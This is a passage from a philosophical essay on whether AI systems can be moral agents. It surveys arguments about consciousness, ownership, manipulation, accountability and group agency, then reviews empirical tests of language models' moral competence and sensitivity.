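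Kant's example of the grieving man who helps others from duty alone shows that an agent can do without sympathetic feeling on a particular occasion. It doesn't settle the matter in Semler's favour, because the man is conscious and knows from experience what it is like to suffer. The example therefore doesn't show that an agent could do without ever having felt anything.

Another objection, from Raffaele Rodogno, is that someone who has never had moral emotions cannot fully grasp what it means for something to be morally wrong. He compares such a being to a blind person who uses a device to detect colours. She can say that a blanket is red, but according to Rodogno she cannot grasp some of the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on what colours look like. Semler replies that this sets the standard too high. We would not say that the blind person has no concept of red,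 and she can learn that people find blue calming and even why. A being without emotions could likewise learn what people resent and use the word "wrong" correctly in complicated cases.

### A minimum of experience

Most of the people in these examples can feel something, so the examples cannot show that an agent without any feeling could be a moral agent. Véliz requires only some experience of feeling. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains, and anyone who has suffered knows enough to dread extreme poverty, even if they have never been poor. On this view, a being that has never felt anything has no basis for imagining anyone's suffering.

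Semler doubts that this starting point helps as much as it seems to. Mel cannot infer what depression is like from having sometimes been sad, and a depressed friend could reasonably be annoyed if she claimed to understand on that basis. We can also see the moral importance of experiences far from our own. People who have never been refugees can understand that being a refugee matters morally, and we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we cannot imagine what that is like for it.

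The example of Mel shows that a little sadness is not enough for understanding depression. Véliz can accept this, since she holds only that some experience is necessary, not that any amount is enough. The octopus is a better example for Semler, but Véliz could say that we know from our own experience that suffering is bad, and can apply this knowledge to the octopus without knowing the details.

Semler therefore asks defenders of the minimum to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, that people want it to stop and how it affects their lives. They must also explain how having felt some pain helps an agent understand morality more broadly, which seems harder. If someone secretly reads his sister's diary and she never finds out, he wrongs her without causing her any pain, and it is not clear why he would need to have felt pain to see that this is wrong.

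Perhaps feeling is needed to understand some moral reasons but not others. A being without feelings might understand why it is wrong to break a promise or take more than a fair share, but not fully understand why torture is wrong. If so, it could be responsible for some wrongs and not others, much as Tony in Todd and Tognazzini's example has a gap in the reasons he can recognise. Neither Véliz nor Semler draws this conclusion, but it would explain why Véliz's argument is most persuasive when the example is stepping on someone's foot.

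Semler's last example is a zombie that has harmed someone. It can say why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim, but it does not know what being harmed feels like. She sees no reason why this gap alone should keep us from holding it responsible, and puts the burden of proof on those who think it should. People who explain responsibility mainly through emotions, as Strawson did, will not accept that burden, and Semler acknowledges that her argument will not convince them.

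She also admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Even people born unable to feel physical pain are not an example, because they can still be lonely, frightened or disappointed. If a future machine passed every test of moral understanding we could devise, that alone would not settle the dispute. Véliz could say that it had imitated understanding, and others could say that a machine able to do so much must have some feelings.

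## Ownership, autonomy and accountability

Some philosophers would refuse to blame a machine for doing wrong even if it understood moral reasons and acted on them. They might say that its engineers gave it its values, that it never commits itself to anything, or that blame could mean nothing to it. Each objection relies on a further condition for moral agency. An agent may have to meet this condition as well as respond to moral reasons, or the condition may replace reasons-responsiveness, so that an agent could qualify without it.

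### Making a mechanism one's own

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the mechanism that produces an action must belong to the agent as well as respond to reasons. Without the ownership requirement, if a surgeon secretly replaced a man's way of making decisions one night, the man would be responsible for whatever the new one led him to do the next morning, provided it responded well enough to reasons.

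A mechanism becomes an agent's own when she takes responsibility for it, which has three parts:

- She sees herself as an agent whose choices affect the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment because of how she makes those choices.
- She holds both beliefs because of her evidence, in an appropriate way.

People normally come to meet these conditions as they grow up. A boy throws a ball indoors, breaks a vase and gets a scolding. After enough experiences like this, he sees that such things happen because of him and that a scolding can be fair. Once he has taken responsibility for acting from habit, he is responsible for each later action he does from habit, even if he gives it no thought.

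Critics doubt that responsibility depends on what people believe about themselves. If a philosophy student became convinced that nobody is ever a fair target for blame, he would no longer meet the second condition, but he would still seem responsible if he stole a bicycle. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that if he resents people who steal from him, he still believes that some people are fair targets for blame. The third condition, which requires people to base their view of themselves on good evidence, is also demanding. A man who accepts blame only because a horoscope told him to does not meet it, yet he seems as responsible for his driving as anyone else.

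The condition would have an odd result for machines. If people generally agreed that machines are not fair targets for blame, a machine that took that agreement as good evidence would never take responsibility, and so would never be responsible.

### Manipulated values

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two people who respond to reasons equally well but differ in their history. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who give Beth values like Ann's while she sleeps. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them.

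Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to philosophy and that Beth, who was brainwashed into thinking like Ann, is not. He concludes that autonomy depends partly on history. Roughly, an agent's values are not her own if other people instilled them in a way that bypassed her capacity to evaluate them. Fischer and Ravizza can reach the same verdict by saying that Beth has not taken responsibility for the mechanism she woke up with. The brainwashers could also make her believe that she is a fair target for blame, but that belief would not be based on her evidence.

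Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a more radical conclusion. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage, he endorses the desire that moves him, and he is able to respond to reasons:

1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain and make him reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in such situations, and have left him alone since.
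3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum grew up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. If earlier causes determine what we do, the argument threatens the view that responsiveness to reasons is sufficient for responsibility, in people as well as machines.

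According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer treats the first two cases differently. In the first, Plum is not responsible because the mechanism behind his action is not his own. In the second, he can be responsible because the programmers acted only at the start of his life, which presumably leaves him time to take responsibility for the way he reasons. Although many people will find it hard to accept that someone can be responsible when others programmed him to reason as he does, the programmers have not turned Plum into a puppet, because the case tests Fischer's theory only if he can still respond to moral reasons.

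### Whether design is a kind of manipulation

A robot that engineers build and then leave alone is in much the same position as Plum in the second case. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use Mele's account to argue that such a robot could not be responsible, even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is autonomous only if nobody instilled its values in a way that bypassed its capacity to evaluate them.
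2. Engineers instil a robot's values in such a way.
3. So an engineered robot is not autonomous.
4. Responsibility requires autonomy, so an engineered robot is not responsible.

The second premise is doubtful. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's existing capacity to evaluate values, but a new robot, like a newborn baby, has no such capacity to bypass. If bypassing requires an existing capacity, the robot's history does not excuse it. If instilling values before the capacity exists also counts as bypassing it, then parents do this to their children, and Ann is no more autonomous than Beth.

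Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, distinguishes limiting what people can do from controlling what they can want. Suppose someone secretly blocks all of a man's options except harming Zoe and harming Walter. If the man wants to harm Zoe and does so, he is still responsible. But he is not responsible if someone has secretly made him unable to consider anything except harming Zoe. Courtenage thinks that design controls what a machine can want, because engineers need to be sure that it will pursue their goal. On his view, a machine that rewrites its own code is still controlled in this way, because it decides what to change by the standards of its original design.

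This last step would excuse people too. A woman who gives up her parents' religion because continuing to pretend seems dishonest may well have learned to value honesty from them, but we do not conclude that they still control her. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently loose design might leave room for responsibility. He imagines a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from people who seem happy. He compares its designers to teachers, who influence us without taking away our freedom to lead our own lives. He does not say how loose the design would have to be.

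If design excuses only when the control is tight enough, the comparison with upbringing is largely right. But a parent can ask a child how his sister felt when he hit her, and the child can see the answer for himself, whereas training changes a language model's behaviour whether or not the model has seen any reason to change. Some upbringing works like this too, since parents reward and scold children long before the children can understand an explanation. It probably matters more whether the agent can later examine the values it received and reject some of them, as in the case of the child whose parents wanted a farmer.

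Ownership is a separate requirement from reasons-responsiveness, because the mechanism that produces an agent's actions can respond well to reasons without being the agent's own. But if an agent can come to own values it got from other people by becoming able to question them, it meets the ownership requirement partly by responding to reasons.

### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

Engineers call a car autonomous if it can find its way without a driver, but philosophers normally have something more demanding in mind. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and distinguish three kinds of agency:

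- Basic agency is goal-directed behaviour that responds to the environment. A bacterium has it when it swims towards food.
- Autonomous agency also requires an agent to set its own goals, choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and examine and revise its values.
- Moral agency requires an agent to be able to guide its behaviour by moral requirements, so that it deserves blame for violating them unless it has an excuse. A bear that steals food from campers has basic agency but is not a moral agent.

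Autonomous agency has two kinds of requirements. Competency conditions concern skills and attitudes, such as the ability to reflect on one's values and enough self-respect to trust one's own judgement. Authenticity conditions require the agent's values to be her own. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that they are if she wants to have the desires she acts on. Critics reply that this is not enough. Suppose a woman's upbringing has taught her that her opinions matter less than her husband's. She may reflect on this, want to go on deferring to him, and still not be governing herself.

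Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who have grown up under severe oppression, because other people impose values on them that they cannot critically revise. They think current systems lack even basic agency because people set their objectives in advance. This view is stricter than Butlin's account of reinforcement learners, and it assumes that a goal given to a system is not a real goal.

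Their comparison with oppression also suggests that moral agency does not require full autonomy. If the deferential wife reads a friend's private letters and spreads what she learns, we would normally hold her responsible. Moral agency also doesn't seem to require the worthwhile options that autonomy does. Formosa and colleagues borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He isn't autonomous in Raz's sense, but if a thirsty child fell into the pit beside him, he could still do right or wrong with the water.

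Formosa and colleagues suggest that a future system without consciousness might have a limited kind of moral agency if it could identify moral considerations and weigh them across many unfamiliar cases. This ability is close to reasons-responsiveness. Of their requirements for autonomy, some ability to revise one's values seems the most likely to be necessary for moral agency. The others are valuable, but they have more to do with whether the agent's life goes well than with whether it can be blamed.

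### Conforming to morality and having one's own

A proposal from Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, separates moral conformity from having a morality of one's own. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of rules in its program merely conforms. To have its own morality, a system would need three capacities that work together:

- Moral reasoning: it works out which moral principles it should follow, besides judging particular cases.
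- Moral intentionality: it intends to do what is right according to the principles it has reached.
- Moral reflection: it examines those principles and revises them when they conflict. A military drone that learns to spare medics because it loses points for hitting them does not meet this condition.

Lu defines the capacities by what they do, so they do not presuppose consciousness. Lu supports the proposal with a comparison from games. Rapid search and human-written rules for evaluating positions can explain how Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaGo later found Go strategies that its designers had not supplied, and professional players began to study them. Lu thinks the best explanation is that AlphaGo had something like insight into the game. Similarly, if a machine developed new moral principles and people learned from them, the best explanation might be that the principles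 were its own.

The comparison works better for means than for ends because the program, like AlphaGo Zero, could not question the goal of winning. Novelty is also a poor sign of ownership. Someone who thinks carefully about the morality her grandmother taught her and decides it is right makes it her own without adding anything new. If the first condition requires an agent to derive its principles without much help, most people would fail it.

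Lu does not claim that an AI system with its own morality would be a moral agent, since that depends on what else moral agency requires. The proposal mostly redescribes responsiveness to moral reasons, but adds that this responsiveness must extend to the agent's own principles. The added requirement seems reasonable if it means only that an agent must be able to notice when a principle leads to something terrible.

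### Whether sampling is choosing

Another argument concerns the way language models produce their answers. A model writes a little at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. The program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such systems cannot be morally responsible:

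1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems that work like current language models have neither of the two things named in step 2, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

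Intrinsic intentionality means that a state is about something for the agent itself, regardless of how others interpret it. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. The third step explains what kind of freedom is missing, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The conclusion already follows from the first two steps and the claim that models lack what the second step requires.

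A compatibilist, who thinks people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, can agree that a random draw is not a choice. Suppose Marta asks a model whether to warn the buyer of her car about its brakes. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.96 and "no" a probability of 0.04, and its answer is drawn at random using those probabilities. Nothing in the draw deserves credit or blame. But if Marta explains that a mechanic replaced the brakes yesterday, the probability of "yes" might fall to 0.2. The compatibilist wants to know what caused that change, because it may be a response to a reason. Engineers can remove the randomness by always picking the most likely token, but that would not change how responsible the model is.

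Keshet accepts that freedom does not require randomness and says his account is consistent with compatibilism, but he argues that models still fail the compatibilist's test because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they write. This assumes that both cannot govern the same process, which the earlier comparison with the shopkeeper's brain cells gives reason to doubt. Keshet also says that engineers do not use sampling in training. That is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but in reinforcement learning it learns from answers it has sampled itself. Neither these objections nor the fact that the model samples shows whether it responded to the state of the brakes or merely to a familiar phrase.

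Courtenage's discussion of randomness helps explain what is right in Keshet's argument. If someone throws a die to decide whether to harm a person, he is responsible for the result because he chose to decide that way. A model did not choose to have its answers sampled, so we cannot blame it for leaving them to chance, but we may still be able to blame it for how probable each answer was.

The more serious part of the argument concerns commitment. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but when a friend points this out, we expect them to withdraw one statement or explain the difference. A model can often do this within a conversation, but it cannot stand by what it said if it has no record of the conversation the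 next day, although engineers can add memory.

Commitment adds to reasons-responsiveness, because an agent could respond well to each situation as it arose and still never treat its own past commitments as reasons. But intrinsic intentionality is part of reasons-responsiveness if a system needs it to recognise any reason at all. In that case, Keshet's real disagreement is with people who think the right internal organisation would be enough for intrinsic intentionality.

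### Resentment and the authority to make demands

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent him only in the second case. Strawson used this example to show that we care about the goodwill or ill will that people's actions express. He called our responses to it reactive attitudes, which include resentment and gratitude for how others treat us, indignation at how they treat someone else, and guilt about what we have done.

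Strawson distinguished two ways in which resentment can lapse. Sometimes we learn that an action did not express ill will, because the person slipped or didn't know. We then excuse the action but still treat them as a responsible person. In other cases, we see that the person is a small child or severely deranged. We then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we try to manage, treat or train someone rather than argue with or resent them. Most people take this attitude toward a machine that gives bad advice.

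On one reading of Strawson, an agent is responsible if our practices treat it as responsible, which makes his account a rival to reasons-responsiveness. But practices can be mistaken, as when people in the Middle Ages put pigs on trial. Fischer and Ravizza combine the two approaches by using reasons-responsiveness and ownership to say which agents are fitting targets of reactive attitudes such as resentment. This explains why we stop resenting someone when we learn that they cannot respond to moral reasons.

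In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall argues that moral obligation consists of demands that members of the moral community have the authority to make of one another. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that it would be better if the pain stopped. This gives him a reason to move, but it gives a similar reason to anyone else who could get him off your foot. You could also demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. That reason is addressed to him and depends on your authority to make the demand. Darwall calls it a second-personal reason.

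Someone can comply with a demand without recognising this authority. The man might move because he is afraid you will hit him. Darwall follows the seventeenth-century philosopher Samuel Pufendorf in distinguishing fear of a penalty from seeing that one would deserve it. To be accountable, the man must be able to make the same demand of himself and blame himself if he fails. Critics object that we also have obligations to babies, who cannot demand anything. Darwall can answer that the rest of us make demands on their behalf.

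Darwall's condition requires an agent to be able to recognise a specific reason, in addition to responding to reasons generally. A machine that tried to reduce anyone's pain might respond very well to suffering and still not recognise that you in particular were entitled to have it step off your foot. It might therefore step back onto your foot if this spared two other people slightly less pain each than it caused you. Whether self-blame also has to feel like something is part of the dispute about consciousness.

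### Openness to dissuasion

An institution must be able to hold people accountable even when they do not accept that its demands are justified. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that a moral agent must be open to dissuasion, meaning that the prospect of a penalty can reliably change what it does. A civil servant, for example, may refuse a bribe because she could lose her job or go to prison. The agent must also be able to understand and negotiate its responsibilities. Schmitz and Bryson think that many social animals have lasting aversions and some AI systems may be able to understand rules, but only adult humans have both capacities.

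Engineers could train a permit-assessing system to avoid penalties. But an operator or an attacker could remove this aversion, or delete the memories it depends on, in a moment. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that AI systems cannot be moral agents and that officials must remain responsible for the systems' actions. Deleting a harmful program, as Floridi and Sanders propose, would stop the harm but would not punish the program.

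Being deterrable by penalties is a rival to responsiveness to moral reasons as a criterion for moral agency. The courier firm's strategist, who leaves a family in a flood because nobody will pay for the rescue, would send the van at once if he faced a large enough fine. Penalties can therefore deter him even if he sees nothing wrong with letting the family drown. Conversely, a dying official with no family or possessions may have nothing to fear from any penalty, but she is still a moral agent who can refuse to lie because lying is wrong.

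Schmitz and Bryson could reply that they are asking whom a bureaucracy can hold to account, and that it cannot rely on every official being honest. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for permits, but an agent might be unsuitable for public office and still deserve blame.

### Groups as responsible agents

People routinely hold companies responsible, even though companies cannot go to prison or feel ashamed. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppy practice throughout the ferry company. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List cites the case because the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. One way to avoid such a responsibility gap is to hold the company itself responsible, but List warns that a gap alone does not make the company a fitting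 target. A hurricane may also do great damage for which nobody is responsible.

List therefore adapts three conditions from *Group Agency* (2011), which he wrote with Philip Pettit:

- Moral agency: the group can judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

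A company's judgements can differ from those of its members, contrary to the objection that it has no judgements of its own. An example based on the problems that List and Pettit study shows how. Three directors of a ferry company must decide whether to fit lights that warn the crew when the doors are open. They agree that the company should fit the lights if crews sometimes sail with the doors open, the lights would prevent this, and the company can afford them.

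| | Crews sail with doors open | Lights would prevent it | Company can afford them | Fit the lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes fitting the lights. But if the company's procedure is to vote on each of the three grounds and accept what the results imply, it must conclude that it should fit them. No director holds that view, so it belongs to the company. If the company then ignored its own conclusion to save money, we could criticise the company as well as the people who let this happen.

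List and Pettit's first condition is very close to reasons-responsiveness, since judging options corresponds to receptivity and responding to those judgements to reactivity. The other two conditions add that the agent must have had the necessary information and a choice. Pettit calls a group "conversable" if we can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. Being conversable also gives a group something like the accountability Darwall describes, because a company's customers, for example, can demand an explanation and the company can recognise that it owes them one.

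A company may be able to respond to reasons only because its members can. If so, its example does not help show that a machine could, because a machine has no members. List replies that what matters is whether the group as a whole responds to reasons, not how, and that a machine might do so by other means. He does not claim that any existing machine does. Courtenage thinks the members matter more than List allows, because they can change a company's aims for their own reasons, so its founders' design never controls it completely.

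In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä also ask whether people and robots together could form a responsible group. The ferry company could become such a group by replacing its directors with software one at a time. List could say that the company remained responsible as long as it responded to moral reasons and had the necessary knowledge and control. Courtenage would probably say that the company stopped being responsible when the last person left, unless the software's design was very loose.

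## How responsiveness to moral reasons is tested in AI systems

To decide whether Jones's deliberation responds to reasons, Fischer and Ravizza have to imagine what he would have done if his neighbour had needed the money for an operation, because nobody can make him take the decision again. Researchers can nearly repeat a language model's decision by giving it the same case twice with one fact changed, without letting its first answer affect its second. They can therefore measure part of what Fischer and Ravizza had to imagine.

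### Measuring responsiveness with pairs of cases

A model that responds to moral reasons should change its decision when a morally relevant fact changes enough to matter, and keep its decision when only an irrelevant fact changes. Suppose a courier firm wants to test a model that decides whether to break a promised delivery. The testers write twenty cases, each in two versions that differ in one fact. In twelve cases the difference should change the decision. For example, a hospital is waiting for blood in one version and for printer paper in the other. In the remaining eight the difference should not matter, because it concerns something like the colour of the driver's cap. The testers can then calculate two rates:

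- Response rate: the number of cases in which a relevant change leads to the right change in the decision, divided by the number of cases with a relevant change.
- Stability rate: the number of cases in which an irrelevant change leaves the decision as it was, divided by the number of cases with an irrelevant change.

Suppose the model makes the right change in nine of the twelve cases and keeps its decision in six of the eight. The table compares this model with one that always keeps the promise and one that decides at random, whose figures are averages.

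| Model | Response rate | Stability rate | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 9/12 = 75% | 6/8 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Always keeps the promise | 0/12 = 0% | 8/8 = 100% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Decides at random | 3/12 = 25% | 4/8 = 50% | 7/20 = 35% |

A tester who looked only at the stability rate would choose the model that never breaks a promise. The last column can also mislead: if the testers had written four cases with relevant changes and sixteen with irrelevant ones, the same model would have handled 80% of them correctly. This is why the experiment on blind refusal needed both rules that deserved compliance and rules that did not.

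The rates are harder to measure than the example suggests. A fact can be relevant without changing the right decision. The number of people trapped matters, for instance, but the van should go to the family whether there are four of them or five. Models that sample their answers may also decide differently when given the same text twice, so the testers have to run each version several times and compare how often the model breaks the promise. With eight cases in the second group, one case changes the stability rate by 12.5 percentage points. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant, which is itself a moral question.

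### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, argue that existing tests can show moral performance but not moral competence, because a model can give an appropriate answer without basing it on the considerations that matter.

Suppose two models help a hospital allocate livers for transplant, and both recommend the patient who will die soonest without one. One model recommends her because her need is urgent, and the other because her name comes first on the list. They perform equally well until somebody sorts the list differently. Haas and colleagues therefore think competence, which means giving the right answer for the right reasons, is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it in many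 situations.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains this as copying the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Training data includes most of the moral questions that experts have written, along with commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory. Haas and colleagues propose new questions that are unlikely to be in that data and that would mislead a model guessing at the expected answer. One example is a case of artificial insemination with very confusing family relationships, which a model relying on familiar word patterns might mistake for incest.

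Another obstacle is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest writing questions in which testers can swap many such details, both relevant and irrelevant, so that they could calculate something like the two rates above. They also want testers to vary the wording and format, because small changes in either can change a model's answer. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

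The remaining obstacle is that moral standards differ between cultures and between areas of life. Whether the person asking for a favour is an older relative matters a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others. Changing this detail in a test case would therefore count towards the response rate in one country and the stability rate in another. Haas and colleagues do not think a cleverer test can remove this problem, and suggest that an international effort may be needed to write tests for particular cultures.

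May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He objects partly because people credit models with moral expertise before anyone has a test for it. The proposed tests rely on what models write, so they could not exclude mere imitation, though imitation would become a less plausible explanation if a model kept passing them on unfamiliar cases.

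Seth Lazar's research group has produced many of the studies that try to measure these abilities. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, define moral competence as the ability to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and to constrain one's behaviour accordingly. The group also uses the phrase "normative competence", and the definition, like Brink and Nelkin's account of normative competence, covers both seeing what is right and acting on it. Zhu and Lazar treat moral reasoning as only a part of this competence, which involves identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations for or against an action, weighing those considerations, and recommending something that fits the result.

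### Finding what matters in a messy case

Most tests give the model some help in identifying what is morally relevant. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight what matters. These scenarios usually leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and use words like "steal" or "lie" that signal what matters morally.

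Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models without this help. They define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Kant's shopkeeper has that ability, but their tests require more. Each model had to list up to five morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one mattered, recommend an action, and say what other information would help.

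The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to criticise a harmful product and risk her relationship with the company that makes it. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the cases, as did members of the public. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, and a further 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at identifying what mattered. The advantages were modest. According to the researchers' statistical model, people would prefer GPT-4o's list of what mattered, the strongest from any model, to the human list about 58% of the time.

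For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. In one of them, Ethan visits a house to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. He is slim and tall, it has recently rained, and a train goes by. The floors are covered with boxes, and the family's three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes. Ethan reports that the house is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is what else he should do. The description never mentions neglect, so a model has to infer that the children matter more than the cat.

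This time, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying the morally relevant features. Claude's estimated chance of beating the human list fell from 53% to 41%. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the human answers in giving reasons for the features it had listed or in reaching a conclusion. This suggests that the models had trouble noticing reasons rather than reasoning from them, much like the man who cannot tell from people's faces that they are in pain.

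This conclusion calls for caution because the two experiments differed in more than the added irrelevant details. The second set of cases was new, so it could not have been in any model's training data, and most of the people judging the answers lived in Britain instead of North America. Kilov and colleagues did not test the same case with and without the irrelevant details, so we cannot tell how much difference the details made. Their measure, like the comparative version of the moral Turing test, depends on which answer people prefer, and style may have influenced those preferences. Professional philosophers also answered the new cases and did no better than the public, so either philosophers are no better at this or the people judging the answers could not tell.

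### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning against a rubric, which is a list of points that a good answer should cover or avoid. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, does this with 1,000 cases and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's group, MINT Lab. For example, a criterion might require an answer about a family dispute to consider everyone the decision affects. Each criterion carries a weight, and another language model decides whether the answer meets it.

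Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Neither a model's size nor its results in science and mathematics predicted how well it did. MINT Lab concludes that models have learned to write inoffensive answers without the reasoning that should support them. The scores don't establish that this reasoning is missing, because an answer can leave out a consideration that the model would have recognised if asked about it.

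Zhu and Lazar tested this possibility by giving models the philosophers' task. Each model had to write a rubric for marking other people's analyses of a case, rather than analyse the case itself. For each of 100 cases, a judge model then estimated how much of the philosophers' rubric the model's rubric covered.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric that its own rubric covered | Score for its ordinary answers |
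|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Every model covered much more of the philosophers' rubric when it wrote its own rubric than when it answered normally. Zhu and Lazar infer that models know most of the relevant considerations and leave some out of their answers because nobody asked for a complete list. This is a fair criticism of the low scores. But the last four models in the table are small, and Llama 3.1 8B's rubric covered more of the philosophers' rubric than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, although Llama's ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Small models may know nearly as much about ethics as large ones, or a long list of standard considerations may cover most rubrics, whoever writes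 the list.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had missed. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the rubrics written by 11 models and 2,542 only in the philosophers' rubrics. Many of the models' extra points were about how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers had slightly more points about consequences, harm and benefit, with 917 to the models' 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the extra material may not count as moral considerations.

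Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 classified 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria for the public cases as failing this standard. It rewrote them in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the results. When Zhu and Lazar re-marked the original answers with the new criteria, the average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

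The increase is hard to interpret. Some of the old criteria required several things at once, and failing an answer that provided most of them seems unfair. But general criteria are also easier to meet. A model can more easily mention effects on the family than explain how losing this job would interrupt a daughter's medical treatment, and the more specific point may be better evidence that the model has thought about the case. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the test barely separated them. The models that revised the criteria were also among those that Zhu and Lazar scored. No philosopher took the original test, so nobody knows whether 70% is a poor result or better than most philosophers would achieve.

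### Adding noise without changing the moral facts

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested noisy cases again in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, fixing some of the problems of the 2025 study. Every case now appears both with and without noise. Language models generated 1,000 cases covering five areas of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in settings ranging from friendships to relations with outsiders. The researchers then added three kinds of noise: a short emotional or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated conversation with a user.

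The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions of each case. To compare the lists without relying on anyone's moral judgement, they used a program that converts texts into series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The maximum similarity score is 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model, which the researchers used as a floor. Lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller and weaker model sometimes scored at or below the floor, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

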